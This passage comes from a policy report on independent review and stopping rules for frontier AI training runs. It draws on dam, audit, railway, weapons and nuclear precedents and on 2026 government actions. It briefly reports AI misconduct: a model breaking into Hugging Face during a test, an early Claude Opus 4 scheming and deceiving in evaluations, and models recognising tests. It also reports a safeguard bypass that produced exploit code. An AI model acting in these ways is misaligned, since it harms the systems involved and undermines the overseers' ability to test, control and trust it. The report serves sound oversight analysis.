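Some harms also have no sensible price. Economists put values on small reductions in the risk of death, but those values make little sense for the loss of a whole society. If *H* is infinite, the formula would rule out every run with any risk, so it wouldn't help a reviewer choose between them. A reviewer could instead set an absolute limit on the probability of the worst outcomes and use the formula for all others.

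*p* also depends on what the developer does. Anthropic's chief executive makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. A reviewer should therefore compare stopping with adding safeguards. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, monitoring the whole of a $225 million run would cost $45 million. If monitoring prevented 30 percent of the expected harm, it would be worth paying for once *p* passed 0.15 percent. Stopping, which prevents 50 percent but costs $200 million, would become the better choice only above about 0.8 percent. Between those two thresholds, the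 right decision is go with conditions.

### Thresholds, safeguards and safety cases

Most AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when to stop, and they don't publish stopping rules in dollars. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection. A model that crosses one passes only with the safeguards set for that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

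Thresholds work only if the company estimates the model's ability correctly. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that entered Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The safeguards also have to be running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, when it also downgraded its February verdict on the risk. A reviewer should therefore check both that a safeguard works in a test and that it is switched on.

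A safety case requires more than a threshold does. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used the method long before AI companies took an interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. The developer makes a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. Reviewers then look for gaps. A weak model may need only a short case, because the developer can show that it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. For a stronger model, the argument must rest on the safeguards or on the model's behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate.

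Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has much of this structure. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (roughly, a hidden and general conflict between a model's goals and its developer's) is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and tests of the model's behaviour. The report rates the problem no lower than "unlikely" in any of these four claims, and only "somewhat unlikely" in two of them.

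Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument divides those odds by three. Four independent arguments reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1 percent. But if all four rely on the same assumption, for instance that the model doesn't recognise tests, they could all fail together if it is wrong. If they overlap so much that they amount to a single argument, the probability is still 25 percent.

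A reviewer also can't tell whether "very unlikely" is low enough without a number or at least a range. The UN's climate panel uses the phrase for any probability up to 10 percent, which is 25 times the 0.4 percent threshold calculated earlier. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a misaligned model wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 80 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent. After a clean result, there is still about a 5 percent chance that the model has the ability. If a model with the ability and no extra safeguards had a one in ten chance of causing the $100 billion harm, *p* would be about 0.5 percent.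 A company that goes ahead unless tests find danger would release the model, while one that had to show a risk below 0.4 percent could not.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Some of those policies have since changed. The table below compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

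| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Why it thinks the benefits justify the risks; in some competitive situations, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at the High level and also during development at Critical | That it has suitable protections for models at its critical capability levels |
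| If evidence is inconclusive | No automatic stop; company leaders judge | No stated level of confidence; in practice it paused work on one model | Mostly internal judgment |

Anthropic has the most demanding written standard, but it doesn't always apply. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says it can't commit to following its own recommendations unless others do. It used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Now it promises to delay as needed to make the strong argument if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own. Neither commitment therefore applies when it is unclear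 what competitors are doing, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

The threshold for a highly capable model concerns automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double its normal rate, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the work. If effective computing normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. Such a speedup is hard to measure while it is happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

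*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that four days later, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall progress, but they show why a gate needs to specify in advance which of the two it applies to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety measures could catch up.

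OpenAI's standard sounds firmer, because it can't release a model at the High level until the safeguards are good enough. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this isn't much of a commitment, because the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In the stopping rule's terms, it was allowing for a low *r*.

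OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was more cautious than this wording requires. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. It still paused work on the model, along with about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and put its largest run on hold. By 1 September it had done more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, so this is not yet a pass standard.

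Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the April 2026 version an improvement, partly because it calls for better security, but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited. In 2025, when tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gave an early warning about weapons knowledge, Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards while it continued testing. This was sensible, but it depended on the company's own interpretation of an ambiguous result.

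When evidence is inconclusive, a better rule would be to delay the run for a named test, with a deadline. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that *p* is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The average is 0.59 percent, so under the base assumptions the run should stop. But if *p* is really 0.1 percent, stopping costs $200 million to prevent an expected $50 million of harm. A test that could tell the two cases apart would have a 90 percent chance of saving that $150 million difference, so it would be worth spending up to $135 million on the test and the delay combined.

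## Choosing, paying and informing the reviewers

A strict pass standard is of little use if the reviewer has a reason to overlook a failure. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. A few months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims' families.

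### The certificate at Brumadinho

Vale, the mine's owner, chose and paid the certifier, TÜV SÜD. In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably fail the check. One important calculation put its safety factor, the dam's strength divided by the load on it, at 1.09, below the recommended minimum of 1.3. The engineer wrote that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign, and that refusing would shut the mine immediately. The firm signed anyway, using a lower minimum of 1.05.

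The engineer later told police that a Vale manager had asked whether the firm was going to sign, which the engineer understood as a threat to the contract. Brazilian prosecutors also allege that another consultancy, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam in 2018 and that Vale then gave the work to TÜV SÜD, which had other consulting contracts with Vale.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Vale with misleading investors about the dam. In its complaint, the SEC accused Vale of knowingly using unreliable laboratory data, hiding important information from its safety auditors and removing auditors who might have refused to certify. Vale settled for $55.9 million in March 2023, so no court ruled on these claims. The emails are good evidence that the engineers had doubts, because the engineers wrote them before the collapse. It is less certain how far the prospect of future business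 swayed the decision, because much of that evidence comes from people with a reason to shift the blame.

A shutdown following a refusal would probably have saved lives, even though the refusal itself would not have made the dam stronger. Most of the dead were working at the mine, many of them in the offices and canteen below the dam.

The courts have been slow to hold anyone responsible. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that hearings for eleven former Vale staff and four TÜV SÜD employees would run from February 2026 to May 2027. It also reported that a higher court reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive in April. In Munich, about 1,500 people are claiming about €600 million from TÜV SÜD. That case has lasted more than five years, and *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) reports that the court is still considering whether the German parent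 company bears any responsibility.

Such delays weaken the threat of liability. Suppose a certifier would lose €4 million of future work by refusing to sign. If it signs and the dam collapses, there is a 50 percent chance that a court will make it pay €600 million. Signing is profitable unless the chance of collapse exceeds about 1.3 percent. If the payment comes ten years later and the firm discounts future costs at 7 percent a year, that threshold rises to about 2.6 percent. Most engineers don't reason like this, but a firm that does will find it easier to win contracts.

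### Standing panels of experts

Large dams often have a panel of outside experts who follow the project for years, in addition to any certifier. The World Bank has long required such a panel for the large dams it finances. The borrower appoints and pays at least three experts, but the Bank must accept them. They serve from project preparation until the reservoir has filled.

The mining industry adopted a similar rule after Brumadinho. The 2020 *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* requires an independent review board for dams whose failure would have the worst consequences. It also requires a separate safety review of those dams at least every five years and bars the same contractor from carrying out two in a row.

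A standing panel can notice when a company quietly drops a recommendation that a newly hired certifier might not know about. Its members are usually senior people who don't depend on one client. But the company normally appoints the panel and decides what to do with its advice. Vale convened a panel of international experts on its dams in 2017 and 2018, and the mine kept operating. Nobody seems to have compared failure rates at similar dams with and without panels, so support for panels comes from engineers' judgment and investigations of particular failures.

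A standing panel would suit a training run fairly well. The same people could examine the plan before pretraining and watch the checkpoints, so they would already know the model's history by the time of the release decision. But they might become attached to a project they had helped to shape.

### Who appoints and who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the AI company to choose and pay its own reviewer. This is quick, and the company knows which experts understand its systems, but it can also look for a lenient one. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the company can try up to five reviewers, and needs only one to pass the model, it has a 67 percent chance of getting a dangerous model through. If two reviewers must both pass the model, the chance of a false pass falls from 20 percent with a single reviewer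 to 4 percent. But if each reviewer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, requiring two passes raises the rate of false stops from 10 to 19 percent.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

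Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their real emissions were higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. This is rare direct evidence that the design of a review can reduce harm. The experiment changed several things at once, though, so it doesn't show whether the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster.

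A government could appoint and pay the reviewers itself, which would remove the commercial tie. But governments have their own interests, such as getting early use of a powerful model, and their review offices can lose staff suddenly, as the Department of Energy's did. Norway takes a middle course, with ministries hiring consultants from a list already approved by the Ministry of Finance. For AI, a regulator could assign reviewers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on the companies, so that the companies fund the reviews without choosing the reviewers.

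Reviewers' fees should never depend on what they find. An explicit bonus for a pass is easy to ban, but a fixed fee can have the same effect when the reviewer hopes to be hired again. Paying for accuracy worked in Gujarat because someone could check the readings. In AI, evaluators could be paid this way for measurements that other testers can reproduce, but rarely for predictions of catastrophic harm, because no one would know for years whether the predictions were right.

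### How long reviewers serve and what disqualifies them

Reviewers who serve for a long time can learn how a company works, but they can also become friends with its staff. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined thousands of audits of factory working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Familiarity isn't the only possible explanation for the first result, since factories may have improved between visits.

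American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to change after five years. AI training methods have changed substantially in less time than that, so a single term of two or three years, which the company can neither shorten nor renew, would probably work better for reviewers. They would then have no reason to please the company in the hope of being reappointed, and staggered terms would keep experienced members in place when others left. However, the company would have to explain its systems to someone new every year or so.

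A reviewer's other business with the sponsor is a more serious problem than long service. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen would have risked losing both fees by being strict. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. An evaluator that also sells an AI company training data, consulting or safety tools would have a similar conflict of interest.

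Rules about people's past jobs are harder to set. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A reviewer who hopes to join a company may go easy on it, and one who has just left may still hold shares in it. But former employees know where problems are likely to be, and much of that knowledge will be out of date after two years away. A reasonable compromise would be to bar people from reviewing models they worked on, require them to sell their shares, and apply a shorter ban to the company's other models.

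### What reviewers may see, and for how long

An honest reviewer can still reach the wrong answer if the sponsor controls the evidence, as Vale allegedly did. At a minimum, an AI company can let the reviewer send questions to a model and read the replies. This protects the company's secrets, but the reviewer can't tell whether the model behaves well because it is safe or because it has recognised a test. Better access would include the model's written reasoning, a version without safeguards, private conversations with staff and records of internal use.

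The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators work inside the company with the same access to systems, tools and offices as the senior staff who assess risk there, except for customers' sensitive data. Such access would make concealment much harder, but it would also give spies more people to target, and a leak could expose a model's weights or methods for misusing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

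So far, companies have largely decided for themselves what access to offer. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, says several companies have voluntarily given some outside organisations access before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, expects developers to decide when to involve assessors and how deeply. It distinguishes assessors who run their own tests from those who only check how the company did its tests. Checking the company's tests is cheaper, but it can miss a danger the company never thought to test for.

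The time reviewers get to test a model has varied. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. METR got about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model, which was more than METR usually received. A 2026 US executive order calls for companies in a voluntary scheme to give the government up to 30 days with models that have advanced hacking abilities before any trusted partner receives them.

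Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it may be too short to understand a surprising result. Anthropic took about two months to revise its first explanation of the 2026 testing incidents. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute considered gaining time by doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembled the final one. Deciding what counts as close is difficult, since a few weeks of reinforcement learning can add new abilities. The institute also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, because a company that has seen the questions can train its next model to pass them.

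Reviewers who have enough time and access can change what a company does. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in the tests. Anthropic published the advice, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. The early version never reached the public, but Anthropic still made the decision.

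### Publishing without the sponsor's consent

METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. There is no sign that OpenAI made METR change its conclusions. Still, readers can't know what an evaluator would have written without such a condition, so they may reasonably trust a favourable report less.

Companies have some good reasons to check a report first. A description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a reviewer may have misunderstood something. The AI Evaluator Forum would therefore give companies a fixed time to remove material such as trade secrets, personal information and security details. They could not remove a conclusion just because it was embarrassing. Evaluators could also take their findings to the company's board without going through the managers responsible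 for the model.

A company could still cite "security" to delete almost anything unflattering. One remedy is to let the reviewer publish the verdict immediately and argue about the details later. Another is to give an unedited copy to a regulator, who can judge whether the deletions were justified. In its letter, the forum also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unfavourable finding. A company's own staff may need protection too, since OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 involved a dispute about contact with METR.

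### The 2026 proposals for AI

The 2026 proposals agree that reviewers need deep access and freedom from the companies' influence, but they differ on how to set up the relationship between reviewers and companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would give the work to federally funded research centres, non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the US government. The paper aims to strengthen the executive order's scheme, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it.

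| | AI Evaluator Forum | Brundage and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The company, which should use several organisations | The company, on standard terms that stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | The Department of Defense |
| Who pays | Open, but no payment may depend on findings | Usually the company for now; other models need urgent study | The government |
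| Disqualifying ties | Ownership or control by an AI company; other significant business with one | Commercial or political influence; recent moves between company and auditor | Outside work that the centre's government agreement forbids |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Deeper at higher levels of assurance | Models that companies submit under the order |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction | A summary or redacted report for the public; the full one for the board and sometimes regulators | The tests of hacking ability are classified |

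The forum's letter is strongest on access and publication, but it has a gap in how evaluators are appointed. A company that chooses its own evaluators can pick agreeable ones without breaking any of the letter's conditions. The letter also includes a call for secure funding but doesn't specify the source. Some signatories work for organisations that evaluate models and could therefore benefit from more demand for evaluations. That doesn't make their conditions wrong, and several would restrict evaluators too.

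Brundage and colleagues say more about how much trust an audit deserves, and propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the technology for the top two levels does not exist yet. The paper also recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw accreditation, so auditors would have something to lose by being lenient as well as by being strict.

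The research centres have the fewest financial conflicts of interest of the three. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would earn nothing from the companies whose models they assess. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they depend on the agencies they would be checking, and an agency that wanted a model quickly could pressure them. The scheme covers only hacking ability, participation is voluntary, and the public could not read the tests. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

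Another option is an industry standards body like FINRA, the non-profit that supervises American stockbrokers. Its members fund it through fees and must follow its rules, and the SEC oversees it. A body like this can pay competitive salaries and update its rules faster than a legislature can. However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it could lose almost any one of them and still fund its work. If six AI companies shared the cost of a similar body equally, each would supply 17 percent of its budget, and a threat to leave would be serious. Government would therefore have to make membership compulsory and appoint a majority of the board.

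Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as security, staffing and whether a company follows its own safety policy. It is a poor substitute for a go/no-go review, because an auditor who came each January would not have seen any of Anthropic's three internal models of 2026 until all of them were in use. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and having an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

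The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* doubts that outside evaluations are worth much. As far as its author knows, none has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. The author also thinks evaluations shift the burden of proof to evaluators, who end up having to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. The first point fairly describes voluntary testing, although Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 suggests that evaluators can have some influence without any power to compel. Whether the burden shifts depends on the rules. If the company has to submit a safety case and the reviewer only looks for gaps in it, the burden stays with the company, and an inconclusive test counts against release.

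### Too few reviewers

All these rules reduce the number of eligible reviewers. Suppose companies finish 20 frontier models a year, and two teams of eight people each spend six weeks reviewing every model. The reviews would take 1,920 person-weeks a year, or about 42 people working full time. If each of the five gates described earlier took as much effort, they would require about 210 people.

Those numbers are small for an industry that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, but reviewers also need rare skills. A team might need specialists in hacking, biology, model training and the detection of deception, and AI companies hire from the same pool at very high salaries. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best candidates, while looser rules would fill the posts faster with people who had recently worked for the companies or hoped to soon.

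Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms without enough expertise could form consortia or subcontract part of the work, much as Norway's reviewers do. A regulator could also apply the strictest rules only to the few people who sign the verdict. Specialists with closer ties to the industry could still help with particular tests, provided they disclosed those ties and someone else could repeat their work.

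The shortage of qualified reviewers is made worse by the pace of AI development, because an evaluator's tests may be obsolete within a year, while dam engineers can use methods that have been stable for decades. Reviewers who start from nothing at each release will spend much of a four-week window learning how the model works. Embedding them in the company from the start of the run would solve much of that problem, but would create the closeness that rotation is supposed to prevent. With so few qualified people, giving reviewers early access and fixed terms is probably better than replacing them often.

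## Who can stop a run

A well-informed reviewer achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings. Some reviewers of large projects can only advise. Some laws require a project to be cancelled unless a senior official intervenes to save it, and some regulators can refuse consent. London's Crossrail railway, American weapons programmes and French nuclear construction show how these powers have worked.

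### Advice only: Crossrail

Crossrail is the railway under central London that opened in 2022 as the Elizabeth line. Crossrail Ltd built it for two public sponsors, the Department for Transport and Transport for London (TfL). The sponsors hired the engineering firm Jacobs as their independent project representative. Jacobs could inspect the work and report to the sponsors but could not give Crossrail Ltd instructions.

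Crossrail Ltd planned to open the central section in December 2018. Jacobs warned repeatedly during 2018 that the date was at risk, but Crossrail Ltd's managers kept to it. On 31 August, just over three months before the planned opening, they announced a delay to autumn 2019. The line opened in May 2022, almost three and a half years late. Its cost rose from the £14.8 billion agreed in 2010 to nearly £19 billion.

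The National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019) found that managers kept to the December date long after they should have seen it was unrealistic. The London Assembly transport committee's *Derailed* (2019) criticised the response to Jacobs's warnings. It also concluded that TfL had played down the risks in updates to the mayor, which TfL disputed. The sponsors had stronger powers to intervene, but these depended largely on Crossrail Ltd's own cost forecasts passing agreed limits, so an optimistic forecast could delay their intervention.

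By 2018 the tunnels were finished, so nobody would have cancelled the railway. Acting on the warnings would have produced a realistic plan sooner, and perhaps a smaller overrun.

Advice can work better than it did for Jacobs. Norway's consultants also only advise, yet by Hanssen's count the government had rejected or shelved more than half of the proposals that reached the early review. One likely reason is that a Norwegian project can't continue until the Cabinet or parliament has received the review and made a decision. Jacobs was reporting on a project already under way, and nobody had to make a decision when a report arrived.

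### Cancellation by default: the Nunn–McCurdy law

The Nunn–McCurdy law, which the US Congress first passed in 1982, applies to large weapons programmes whose cost per unit rises too far. It sets limits on growth from both the original baseline and the current one, which the Pentagon may have revised.

| Breach | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
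| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% | The programme ends unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it |

The secretary has 60 days to certify that the programme is essential to national security and that no acceptable alternative costs less. The secretary must also certify that the new estimate is reasonable, that the programme is a higher priority than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. A certified programme still loses its most recent milestone approval and needs a new one.

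Most programmes survive a breach. GAO counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and early 2011. The best-known cancellations from those years are a Navy missile defence system in 2001, an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a presidential helicopter in 2009. If these were the only ones, 44 of the 47 programmes continued. The cancellation rate after critical breaches would be higher, because a significant breach requires only a notice.

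In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach by Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III. The Pentagon certified the programme that July after concluding that no cheaper alternative would meet the need. The estimated cost was $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate of $77.7 billion. The Pentagon also withdrew the programme's approval for full development and ordered a restructuring that would delay it by several years. The law forced the Pentagon to re-examine the programme but didn't come close to ending it.

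The weakness is that the person who can rescue a programme leads the department that wants it. An AI company would have the same problem if it stopped any run that reached a danger threshold unless the chief executive certified the run as essential, because almost any run would look essential with a rival close behind.

The trigger can also go off for the wrong reason. Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 100 aircraft for $10 billion but buys only 70 for $8.75 billion. The cost per aircraft rises from $100 million to $125 million, which is a critical breach even though the programme's total cost has fallen.

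### A binding veto: nuclear construction

In nuclear construction, a hold point is a stage the builder may not pass without the regulator's consent. Fuel loading is the most important one, because an accident before then can release very little radiation.

The French regulator, ASN, enforced this hold point at Flamanville 3, a reactor that the state-owned company EDF was building in Normandy. EDF's safety case assumed that the main steam pipes would not break, so the welds on them had to meet an unusually high standard, and many did not. Eight of the faulty welds were between the two walls of the containment building, where they were very hard to reach. EDF asked to start the reactor first and repair them around 2024. In June 2019 ASN refused and told EDF to repair them before start-up.

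That October, EDF raised its cost estimate by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion, and moved fuel loading from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022. The increase, which included the wider costs of delay, came to almost €190 million per weld. ASN allowed EDF to load the fuel in May 2024.

In 2015 ASN announced that the steel in parts of the reactor vessel contained too much carbon. EDF had already installed the vessel, and removing it would have been extremely disruptive. After further tests, ASN accepted the vessel on condition that EDF later replace the lid. The decision may well have been technically right, but it shows that a veto is much harder to use once the work is in place.

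ASN had two advantages that a reviewer of AI models might lack. Its commissioners served single six-year terms, and ministers could not dismiss them for an unpopular decision. EDF also couldn't move the reactor to another country, whereas an AI company may be able to train or serve a model elsewhere. Flamanville is evidence that a veto can stand even when it costs over a billion euros, but nobody can know whether this one prevented an accident, because the eight welds might never have failed.

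### The American arrangement for AI

On paper, the United States has chosen something close to the Crossrail model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

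Participation in the program may be voluntary, but those who decline can still be designated, according to Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but would share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but not open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026. At a meeting in August, officials showed invited companies the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to another Axios *Scoop* from September 2026.

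Outsiders have learned very little since. The group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

### The interventions of summer 2026

Ten days after signing the order, the government showed that it could also act without a company's consent. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the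 US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on other models, and all of them, including much weaker ones, could do it. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

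On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

If Anthropic's account is right, this was largely a false stop, since the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. According to the company, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. But the government has not published its evidence, so the only detailed account comes from Anthropic, which lost the business. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

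Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June it began a preview for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

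OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes clear that the company was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. OpenAI assessed the model as below the Critical threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The model launched publicly on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. When an Axios *Scoop* of July 2026 described this as a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies make the decisions about releases.

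### Is this licensing?

Critics from across the political spectrum think the Trump administration is in effect licensing AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. On this view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other company, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was hardly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement involuntary licensing, and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

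A rough calculation shows how a request can work like an order. OpenAI's preview delayed the public launch by 13 days, while Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. Counting only lost days, a company should refuse a similar request unless it thinks the chance that refusing will lead to a shutdown is above 68 percent. But a shutdown also cuts off customers who already depend on the model. If a day of shutdown does three times as much harm as a day of delay, the company should comply once the chance exceeds about 23 percent. After 12 June, an estimate that high could have seemed reasonable.

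Unlike a company that must wait for a licence, OpenAI could legally have launched without an answer from the government, which would then have needed some other legal power to stop it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the June order most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. A company could challenge such an order in court, but the case could easily last longer than the restriction.

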